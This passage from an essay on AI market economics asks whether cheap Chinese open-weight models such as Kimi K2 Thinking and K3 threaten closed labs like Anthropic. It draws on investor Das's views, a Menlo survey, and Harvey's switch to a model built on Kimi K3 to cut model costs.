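Meta earns its money from advertising, so it can afford to make models cheap for everyone and weaken companies that depend on selling them. PitchBook applies this argument to the low price of Muse Spark, a later Meta model. The same incentive would have applied to Llama, which Meta gave away.

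### Praising Kimi while backing Anthropic

Das can be enthusiastic about K2 Thinking and still bet on Anthropic if good open-weight models win few corporate customers. Menlo's December survey, which began the day after Moonshot released K2 Thinking, fits this explanation well. The survey found that companies were spending a smaller share of their money on open-weight models than a year before, even though the models had improved a great deal. Das put his name to that finding within five weeks of writing that a Chinese model was number one.

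Companies could hardly have moved their work to K2 Thinking in under three weeks, so the survey shows only how they had responded to older, weaker models. By July 2026, even before K3 arrived, Chinese open-weight models held the top five places on OpenRouter, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). An unnamed AI investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95% of companies' requests and leave 5% for OpenAI or Anthropic. Quartz's *A little-known Chinese AI startup shook Wall Street* concluded almost the opposite of what Das did: "There is no moat in AI right now".

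Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, is probably the most worrying case for a closed lab. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* that Harvey's gross margin fell from about 50% to minus 50% by June 2026 because of what it paid for models. At minus 50%, a company spends $1.50 to deliver each dollar of sales. Harvey's margin turned positive after it built a model on Kimi K3. Das's argument would predict that Harvey would keep paying for the best model, because legal work is difficult and mistakes are expensive. Harvey is one company, but any startup that resells a closed model's output has the same reason to look for something cheaper.

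Das is not known to have responded to the events after K3, but he could use the December report's argument that when models get cheaper, people use so much more of them that total spending rises. Something like this happened after DeepSeek's releases in early 2025. The Axios columnist who had warned that DeepSeek could be an "extinction-level event" for venture firms that had bet on the big labs later conceded that OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues had grown massively. Anthropic's growth in the first half of 2026 also supports the argument, though that period ended two weeks before K3 came out. Anthropic's valuation when its shares began trading, four months after K3, makes sense only if investors expect many customers to keep paying a premium for Claude.
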